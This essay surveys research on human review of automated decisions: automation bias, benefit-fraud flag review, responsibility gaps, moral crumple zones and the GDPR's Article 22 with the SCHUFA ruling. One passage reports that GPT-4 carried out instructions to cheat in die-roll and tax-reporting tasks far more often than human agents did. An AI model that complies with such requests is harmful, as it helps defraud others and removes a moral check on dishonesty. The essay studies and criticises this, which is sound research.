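Reviewers can also do better in real decisions than the laboratory results suggest. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners see a risk score before deciding whether to open an investigation. A technical fault had caused the system to miscalculate some scores. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Information from the call that the score did not use probably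 helped them.

A larger experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether reviewers would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran it for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants, chose one from each pair, and earned more if the chosen applicants performed well. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

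Participants followed the two models about equally, and neither very much. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers therefore concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, or too little reliance on software, rather than automation bias.

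Professionals who rejected much of the software's advice were still influenced by its bias. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those advised by the fair model showed no such preference and those advised by the discriminatory generic model tended to favour men. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. This suggests that employers cannot rely on individual reviewers to correct a biased system.

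The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is awkward for institutions, which usually buy software hoping it will outperform their staff.

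### Language models and "cognitive surrender"

Much of the work since 2025 concerns language models such as ChatGPT, which give reasons for their advice in fluent prose. These models can help a great deal when used well. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports a randomised trial with 58 participants in which physicians with access to GPT-4o scored 71 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43 percent for those using conventional resources.

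*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports another trial in Pakistan, which tested how physicians perform when the AI's advice is wrong. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, but for half of the physicians the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. This group scored 73.3 percent, while the others scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

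That gap is an average over all six cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about twice as large. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group that worked without advice, so it cannot show whether the misled physicians would have done better alone.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include such a group. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their usage, cognitive surrender is broader than automation bias and means that a person stops reasoning about the problem and takes the system's judgement as their own.

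In their first experiment, 359 participants tried to solve seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten. Two thirds of the participants could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

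Participants consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it about 80 percent of the time. People without AI solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. People with AI were also more confident than those who worked alone, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

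The 80 percent figure somewhat overstates how many people surrendered. People working alone got most of the puzzles wrong, so some who followed the AI would have reached the same answer themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is better evidence of harm because it measures the AI's net effect on people's answers.

Trials in working clinics may produce a different result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. The researchers could not reliably tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But this does not show whether the physicians would have noticed a wrong assessment.

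### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert, while Dratsch and Skitka asked whether people follow an algorithm when it is wrong. Someone who accepts bad advice from any source would show no bias in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch experiments but a serious bias in the other studies.

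The participants and their task also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts doing work similar to their own. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists and the Pakistani physicians were experts too.

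A better explanation for the contrast between radiologists and call screeners is that the screeners, in Allegheny County, had a separate source of evidence to check. A radiologist looks at the same image as the AI system, so a radiologist who is unsure has nothing further to consult. HMRC staff in the Child Benefit pilot also had separate evidence, in the payroll records they checked. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently.

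Feedback probably also matters, because people can only learn when to distrust a system if they find out when it was wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they never found out. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right, which weakened cognitive surrender but did not eliminate it. A benefits officer gets less feedback than that, because an honest claimant who gives up without appealing looks the same in the files as a fraudster.

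In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 participants, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle clearly reduced accuracy. But people with the time limit followed wrong advice about as often as people without it (72 percent and 75 percent of the time, respectively). Giving reviewers more time is therefore unlikely to be enough if they have no reason or means to use it for checking.

Finally, people who see the machine's answer first may never form a view of their own. Almost all of the experiments above either showed participants the output from the start or let them ask for it at any point, so they provide little evidence about reviewers who commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. No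 single figure for how often people catch errors would apply across all these settings.

### What review does to the 100,000 claims

In the earlier example, the software flagged 5,850 of 100,000 claims, and 900 of those were fraudulent. Suppose reviewers clear half of the wrong flags and 10 percent of the right ones.

| | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
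| Before review | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| After review | 810 | 2,475 | 25% |

The reviewers have cleared 2,475 honest people, which is a real benefit. They have also cleared 90 frauds, so the office now misses 190 of the 1,000 instead of 100. About three in four of the people still flagged are honest, even though a member of staff has looked at every file.

If reviewers clear a share *a* of the wrong flags and a share *b* of the right ones, the share of the remaining flags that are right is 900(1 − *b*) ÷ [900(1 − *b*) + 4,950(1 − *a*)]. If they clear 10 percent of the right flags, they would have to clear 84 percent of the wrong ones for half of the remaining flags to be right, and 98 percent for nine in ten to be right.

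If reviewers accepted four out of five wrong flags, as Shaw and Nave's participants did with wrong answers, only 17 percent of the remaining flags would be right, which is hardly better than with no review. This is only an illustration, because the participants were solving puzzles, not reviewing benefit claims. But a deployer that has never measured *a* and *b* cannot know which of these situations it is in.

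### Which designs of review have evidence behind them

Asking reviewers to reach their own judgement before they see the machine's reduces over-reliance, according to experimental research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how AI systems use software tools. It also gives the institution a record of how often the output changes a reviewer's mind. The EDPS suggests this approach for tasks that are not urgent, and the Department for Work and Pensions goes further with its fraud model by never showing staff the score. However, forming a judgement first means the reviewer has to do the whole job, which removes much of the time saved by the software.

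The best order may also depend on the task. In recruitment, people who first looked at an algorithm's list of candidates and then searched for more themselves ended up with a fairer balance of men and women. These reviewers were adding to the output rather than deciding whether to accept it.

Telling reviewers which outputs to doubt also looks promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial with 72 physicians and six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians saw the system's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). However, the traffic light is itself an automated assessment, and it would give false reassurance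 if all three models made the same mistake.

The evidence on training is mixed. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka taught one group about automation bias and how to avoid it. These students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid had missed. Neither ordering students to verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" next to each one made a significant difference. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias. Skitka's results suggest that this awareness could make people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but the Pakistani physicians made many mistakes despite their 20 hours of training.

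Explanations can make reviewers better or worse at catching a machine's mistakes. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations did the most damage when they came with simple explanations. In a more recent experiment, radiologists did better when a language model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave only an answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. An explanation that points to a payslip an officer can open is therefore more useful than a list of factors and weights.

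A second reviewer may help less than expected. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, although the second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve. In the benefits example, a second reviewer as good as the first would raise the share of flags that are correct from 25 to 37 percent, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. If both read the same file and find the same things convincing, the second check adds little. The EDPS describes a version in which neither reviewer knows the other's decision, which should at least stop one from copying the other.

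Reviewers also need the time and authority to disagree. The Polish case is strong evidence of this, although it is a case history rather than an experiment. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the Joint Research Centre's work, recommends giving decision-makers clear guidelines on when to override a system and access to data on their own performance and possible biases.

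To collect such data, an institution needs cases with known answers. Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS gives no figures for how much this improves detection. A benefit office could similarly mix closed cases with known outcomes into its reviewers' work, including wrong flags and frauds that the software missed, to see how many wrong flags the reviewers clear.

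## Who is to blame when a person follows a wrong output?

A benefits officer who accepts a wrong fraud flag and stops an honest claimant's payment helps cause the harm, but is not blameworthy for that alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, blame usually requires that a person contributed to the outcome, could have foreseen it and was free to act differently. An officer with three minutes per file, no access to payslips and a manager who discourages overrides meets the first condition but perhaps not the other two.

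Excusing the officer doesn't settle who else is to blame. Several people can be at fault for the same harm, and sometimes nobody is.

### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to find anyone who would answer for harm. She considered people to blame for a harm if their faulty actions caused it, and described four barriers that hide the cause, hide the fault or let the person at fault escape the consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the same barriers to machine learning.

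The most familiar barrier to assigning blame is the problem of many hands, already seen in the Child Benefit case. In machine learning, one team chooses the data, another trains the model, often starting from one released by a different company, and a third monitors it in use. When the result is harmful, it is hard to tell whose contribution mattered, but that does not mean nobody was at fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had fallen asleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had fitted no warning light for the captain. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how responsible each of them was.

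"Bugs" are a barrier to accountability because developers can present errors as a natural hazard of software. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since every model makes some mistakes. If a tumour detector is 94 percent accurate, as the company promised, the company can call each missed tumour an expected error, even though somebody decided that 94 percent was good enough to use on patients.

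People can also make the computer a scapegoat, though it cannot be at fault even if it helped cause the harm. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Saying "the computer decided it was fraud" also makes the computer a scapegoat if the inquiry ends before anyone asks who chose the cut-off.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for damage the products cause. They may also cite trade secrecy to deny access to auditors who could find the fault.

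Many people contributed to Robodebt, but the software had no bug and worked as the department intended. It took a Royal Commission to establish which officials had known about the legal problem. The barriers delayed accountability, but identifiable people were at fault.

### Does a learning system leave nobody to blame?

With some machines there may be nobody to find, according to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument runs as follows:

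1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A learning system acts on rules it has drawn from experience, so neither its developer nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. Therefore, neither of them deserves blame when it goes wrong.

Matthias thinks the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible while the machine works as its operating manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But a machine that changes its own behaviour has no complete specification.

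One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer in images of biopsied cells, for use in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false positives. If the software tells a healthy patient that they have cancer, Matthias does not blame the programmer, who favored the less dangerous kind of error. He also rejects having an expert check each diagnosis, because a clinic with an expert would not have needed the software.

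The second premise is strongest for systems that keep learning in use, such as the lifts in Matthias's example, which adapt to the traffic in a building. But a developer can freeze a model after training and test it on cases with known outcomes. The developer can then estimate how many errors there will be and who will suffer from them, even though nobody can predict each one.

If an office knows that most of its flags are wrong and stops people's money on a flag alone, it has foreseen the harm, even if it could not have said which claimants would suffer it. Matthias seems to have been too quick to dismiss such statistics as no help on the ground that a given lift may not run near its best even if 97 percent of lifts do.

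Many critics of Matthias therefore look at the choice to deploy the system. Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm, and argues that they can be responsible because they are in command. HCSS (2025), a Dutch security think tank, published a similar argument that politicians and commanders are responsible for unjust harm from the use of a weapon if they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable. The equivalent in a benefit office is the senior official who introduces a fraud model without measuring its false positives.

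This reply covers unreasonable risks better than reasonable ones. If a clinic had good evidence that the cancer software would save many lives, it may have done nothing wrong by using it, even though some patients would receive a false diagnosis. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) accept that such a harm may be blameless. They argue that when a harm isn't blameless, the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators, so there is never blame that no one bears. They think the real task is to build machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable.

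Other philosophers disagree about whether a responsibility gap would matter. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, Daniel Tigard holds that there is nothing to bridge once the concepts are clear. Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create gaps but doubts that these gaps need be a problem. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. John Danaher welcomes some gaps in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, because some choices are tragic, meaning that every option sacrifices something of moral importance. Stopping an honest person's benefit is rarely a tragic choice, since the office could usually have checked first.

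The responsibility gap is most plausible when no institution operates the machine. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that trades shares from bank accounts it controls and has no identifiable owner. Blame is easier to assign when a benefit office, insurer or police force uses software, because somebody there chose to use it.

### Four gaps with different remedies

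Part of the disagreement comes from treating responsibility as a single thing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. The table applies their scheme to a benefit office, using illustrative examples that are not from the paper.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone involved in a wrong debt has a fair excuse |
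| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | An officer cannot tell a claimant why the software flagged them |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its actions to a forum | A contractor owns the formula and Parliament cannot examine it |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers improve the detection rate and nobody monitors false positives |

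No single remedy would close all four gaps. Better explanations would help the officer answer the claimant but would not make anyone responsible for monitoring false positives. A law requiring the office to pay for every wrong debt would compensate claimants, but the office could pay without explaining itself. Giving auditors access would help Parliament more than the officer.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise proposals that rely only on new technology or new legal rules. They favour designing the whole system of people and software to respond to the relevant human reasons and abilities, though they only sketch how. They point out that Matthias addressed only culpability, and that bureaucracies can create responsibility gaps even without learning software.

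They worry that culpability gaps reduce people's incentive to prevent harm. If nobody expects to be blamed, nobody has much reason to be careful.

### Do people behave worse when a machine acts for them?

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested a related worry, that people will cheat more if they can leave the cheating to a machine. In their first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so they could make money by lying. One group reported the rolls themselves, while the other three instructed a simple program to do it:

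| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| They chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples to train the program | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Participants who wrote rules had to specify the lie, whereas those who turned the dial could ask for profit and leave the method to the program. In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

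The figure for the dial depends partly on the researchers' decision to count every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. But the main findings held when they compared the sizes of the reported rolls instead. The stakes were also small, at no more than 60 cents a person.

The next two studies used written instructions. In the first, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a language model to report die rolls. They were about equally likely to ask either one to cheat. In the second, on declaring income for tax, people intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and humans 85.0 percent, a small difference. The results suggest that people cheat more through a machine than in person, but give little evidence that they ask machines to cheat more than they ask other people to.

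*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that GPT-4 followed instructions to cheat fully in a die-roll task 93 percent of the time. Human agents did so 42 percent of the time, even though they earned a bonus for complying. In a tax task, the figures were 61 and 26 percent. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance with cheating instructions more than general reminders about honesty did. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

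An official who asks for a system that maximises savings is in a similar position to a participant turning the dial towards profit, although none of the participants was running a benefit office. The official does not have to tell anyone to pursue doubtful debts. A clerk given the same vague target might refuse to send a notice that looked wrong, so removing clerks can remove a moral check as well as a check on accuracy.

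### The reviewer as a crumple zone

When a clerk still has a role in an automated decision, the clerk may get the blame if it is wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame for a system's failure, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

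Elish discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Accounts of the crash stressed the pilots' errors, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. Cooper and colleagues describe companies that treat "the human user as scapegoat" when the real problem is a misleading interface.

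An article on AIhub adds that reviewers quietly correct errors before anything fails, and that the organisation then credits the software with the reliable result. The staff who removed wrong matches in HMRC's Child Benefit pilot did this kind of work, and someone who looked only at the matches they let through would have thought the travel data better than they were.

Experiments suggest that people do place blame this way, though not in every setting. Earlier research found that people blame an AI more than a human for the same error. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a human and an AI share responsibility as a team, people instead shift it from the AI to the human.

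Following an AI's advice also shifts slightly less responsibility to the adviser than following a human's advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed selfish advice. On a measure where higher scores put more responsibility on the adviser, human advisers scored 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7. This small difference did not lead participants to punish people less for following human advice than for following AI advice.

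Reviewers may not see how much the system has constrained them. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a support system left people overseeing an AI with six, four, two or only one possible intervention. The number of options did not change how responsible participants judged the AI and its developer to be. Accepting responsibility does not guarantee vigilance either. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study of self-driving cars in which respondents generally accepted responsibility, but those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough to take over.

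These studies measure whom people hold responsible, but they don't establish who should be. Being the last person to handle a file does not by itself make a reviewer a moral crumple zone, meaning someone blamed for a failure they had little control over. An officer deserves some of the blame if they ignored a payslip that disproved the debt and had the time and authority to act on it.

### When is it reasonable to defer?

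A reviewer who follows a wrong output is easier to excuse if following it was reasonable at the time. Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90 percent of files, a reviewer who sees the same evidence is correct in 80 percent, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 files in every 100. The software will be right on 18 of those and the reviewer on eight, so a reviewer who overrode the software at every disagreement would make ten more errors than one who always followed it.

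But the relevant measure is the system's reliability on the kind of output the reviewer sees. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, an officer who accepted every flag because the software was "95 percent accurate" would be wrong on 85 percent of those flags.

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons when a source is more reliable than they are. Linda Zagzebski, building on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, argued in 2012 that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. This applies when the person is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out alone. A less reliable person who keeps weighing their own reasons will sometimes depart from the authority's belief, and most of those departures will be mistakes.

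Critics such as Jennifer Lackey treat an expert's judgement as evidence to weigh along with everything else. They object that someone who has set aside their own reasons cannot tell when the expert is badly wrong.

Suppose software flags a claimant for hiding earnings in March, and the claimant produces an employer's letter showing that the job ended in January. Zagzebski's argument doesn't require the officer to ignore the letter if the software never had it, though a crude version of her view would, because following the software may no longer be the more reliable course. For Raz, an authority's instruction replaces the reasons the authority was supposed to weigh, and the letter was not among them.

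The two views differ more when the reviewer and the software have the same evidence, such as a mammogram. Under Zagzebski's view, a radiologist less reliable than the software would set aside their own reading, while under Lackey's they would give it some weight.

If 90 percent of flags are right, there are nine dishonest claimants for every honest one among those flagged. The letter therefore makes honesty more likely than dishonesty only if an honest claimant is more than nine times as likely as a dishonest one to produce it. If 80 percent of honest claimants could produce such a letter and 4 percent of dishonest ones could forge it, the letter raises the chance that this claimant is honest from 10 to 69 percent. A simple denial, which perhaps 95 percent of honest and 80 percent of dishonest claimants would offer, raises it only to 12 percent. If the software had already taken the letter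 into account, the officer would be counting it twice.

Even so, there is good reason to restrict overrides. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But in a 1989 review of research on clinical judgement, Meehl and two colleagues concluded that clinicians see too many such exceptions, and are wrong more often than right when they depart from a formula. A sensible rule for a benefit office would allow overrides based on specific evidence that the software lacked, but not on a general impression that the claimant is honest.

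The officer can postpone the decision and call the employer. An officer who had the letter and could have called, but stopped the money anyway, deserves blame. If the office prohibited overrides or hid the letter from the officer's screen, whoever designed the process deserves much of that blame. If nobody had the letter or any reason to ask for one, the officer may have reasonably deferred to the output and still made the wrong decision.

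Some cases remain unclear even to a careful reviewer. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* considers a radiologist who defers to a system without being able to resolve the uncertainty, and proposes that the people involved take shared responsibility for the outcome. This could give the patient someone to ask for an explanation. But accepting responsibility afterwards doesn't mean that the radiologist was at fault, and a hospital that simply assigns it to the radiologist creates another crumple zone, where a person absorbs the blame for a system's failure.

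Deference may also have a moral drawback when the output is right. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that someone facing a life sentence, or the refusal of life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what is at stake for them. She limits the claim to some high-stakes cases, which she thinks the public should help to define. Her claim does not require overruling an accurate system, which could do the person more harm than good. But a reviewer who approves outputs without reading the files cannot give people the kind of decision she thinks they deserve, however accurate the system is.

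## When does the law treat a decision as made by the machine?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that seriously affect people and rest "solely" on automated processing. The restriction does not apply when a person makes the decision, so an institution may try to avoid it by having someone approve every output without opening the file.

A person who receives a fully automated refusal can generally ask for a human to review it, contest the result and learn about the logic behind it. If a clerk clicked "approve" on the refusal first, the institution can reply that the clerk made the decision and that those rights don't apply. If that argument succeeds, the person has fewer rights than someone whose file no human touched. The GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy and fairness, still apply, but they don't entitle anyone to human review. The person's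 rights therefore depend largely on what the clerk has to do before the law treats the decision as the clerk's own.

### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject to" certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if no affected person objects. The prohibition applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

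The GDPR does not define "decision". The court reads the word broadly enough to include a calculated score as well as a formal act such as refusing a loan.

In guidelines from 2018, European data protection regulators interpreted "solely" to cover some decisions that a person has handled. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role, and that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge those staff had. An institution that relies on its reviewers may therefore need evidence of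 what they actually do.

Losing a benefit is a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions the article covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. A flag from the British fraud model typically delays a benefit advance by a day, which is a harder case to classify. The delay would be a nuisance to most people but could be serious for someone with no money for food.

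An organisation may take a solely automated decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Public bodies mostly need the second exception, which covers decisions authorised by law. The preamble mentions that a law might authorise such decisions to combat fraud and tax evasion. Consent is a poor basis for a benefit office's decisions, because people who need the money can hardly refuse.

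Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU added that a law authorising automated decisions must require suitable statistical methods and measures to minimise errors. The law further limits decisions based on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers both machine learning and software that follows fixed rules. If Robodebt had run in the EU, the article would probably have covered the debts it calculated by averaging income, wherever no officer took a real part in the decision.

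### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the others have. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman the court calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong.

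SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

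The CJEU ruled that a credit score could itself count as an automated decision. The score fell within the broad meaning of "decision", and software had produced it. It also significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant, because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

The court then considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have decided anything. The bank might have to explain its refusal but generally couldn't, because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. OQ would therefore have a right to an explanation but no reliable way to get one from either company.

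Under the ruling, SCHUFA could still produce credit scores, but only if one of the three exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law provided one. It had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated how organisations use a score but not how an agency produces it.

### The developer that only advises

Many developers describe their products as decision support. After SCHUFA, that description does not settle whether Article 22 applies to them, because the court looked at what lenders did with the score. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

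Suppose a company scores insurance claims for fraud on its own servers and sends the results to two insurers. The first rejects 97 of every 100 claims with a high score. The second has its staff interview each claimant and rejects 40. The law would probably treat the score as the company's own decision in the first case but only as advice in the second, even though the calculation is the same. The company therefore has to find out how its customers use the scores. A contract requiring them to use their own judgement would be little help to the company if they didn't do so.

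It is unclear how much reliance is too much. Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but the court did not say whether refusal in 80 percent would be. A refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because the first insurer might have investigated every claim thoroughly and found that the score was nearly always right.

Article 22 does not normally bind a developer that sells a program and never handles decision subjects' data. It binds the organisation that determines why and how to process the data, which in this case is normally the deployer. The deployer then both produces the score and makes the final decision, as does a department that builds its own fraud model. Such an organisation cannot claim that somebody else holds the formula, so one of the court's reasons for treating the score as a separate decision no longer applies. It is uncertain whether the court would extend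 the SCHUFA ruling to a single institution, so the quality of the institution's human review matters more.

If Article 22 covers a developer's score, the developer must qualify for one of the article's exceptions and give the decision subject the kind of explanation that the CJEU later described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It cannot avoid either requirement by arguing that its customer made the decision.

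### Britain loosened the rule, and the EU may not

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. An organisation no longer has to fit most automated decisions into one of the three exceptions. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's note on a Dutch penalty, explains that an organisation can now rely on its "legitimate interests", a flexible legal basis that requires it to weigh its purposes against the interests of the people affected. The organisation must tell those people about the automated decision and let them contest it and obtain human review. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

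The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can also specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful. Since ministers run departments that use automated assessments, they could be setting the test for their own officials.

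The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026. According to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), the regulator expects businesses in the draft to assess thoroughly how much humans are involved, and urges caution about letting a tool make the final decision rather than only analyse candidates' data. But analysis can also settle the outcome, as it did for OQ. If recruiters reject everyone with a low score, the scores in effect determine the shortlist. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

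The British approach is defensible because an organisation that can automate openly has less reason to employ a nominal reviewer, and the people affected at least learn that software made the decision. But they must do more to protect themselves. Under the older rule, the organisation needed an exception before it automated anything, whereas the British safeguards mainly help people who notice a mistake and contest it.

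In November 2025, the European Commission also tried to change Article 22 by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. Its draft replaced the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a statement that organisations may take them in the same three situations. Under the draft, automation could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Under a strict reading of the current article, a bank that could employ loan officers might struggle to show that it needs software to decide on loans.

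AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. The new wording might have changed less than this objection suggests, because the three exceptions would have remained. But it could have weakened the CJEU's interpretation of Article 22 as a prohibition, which protects people even if they don't know they have a right they could invoke.

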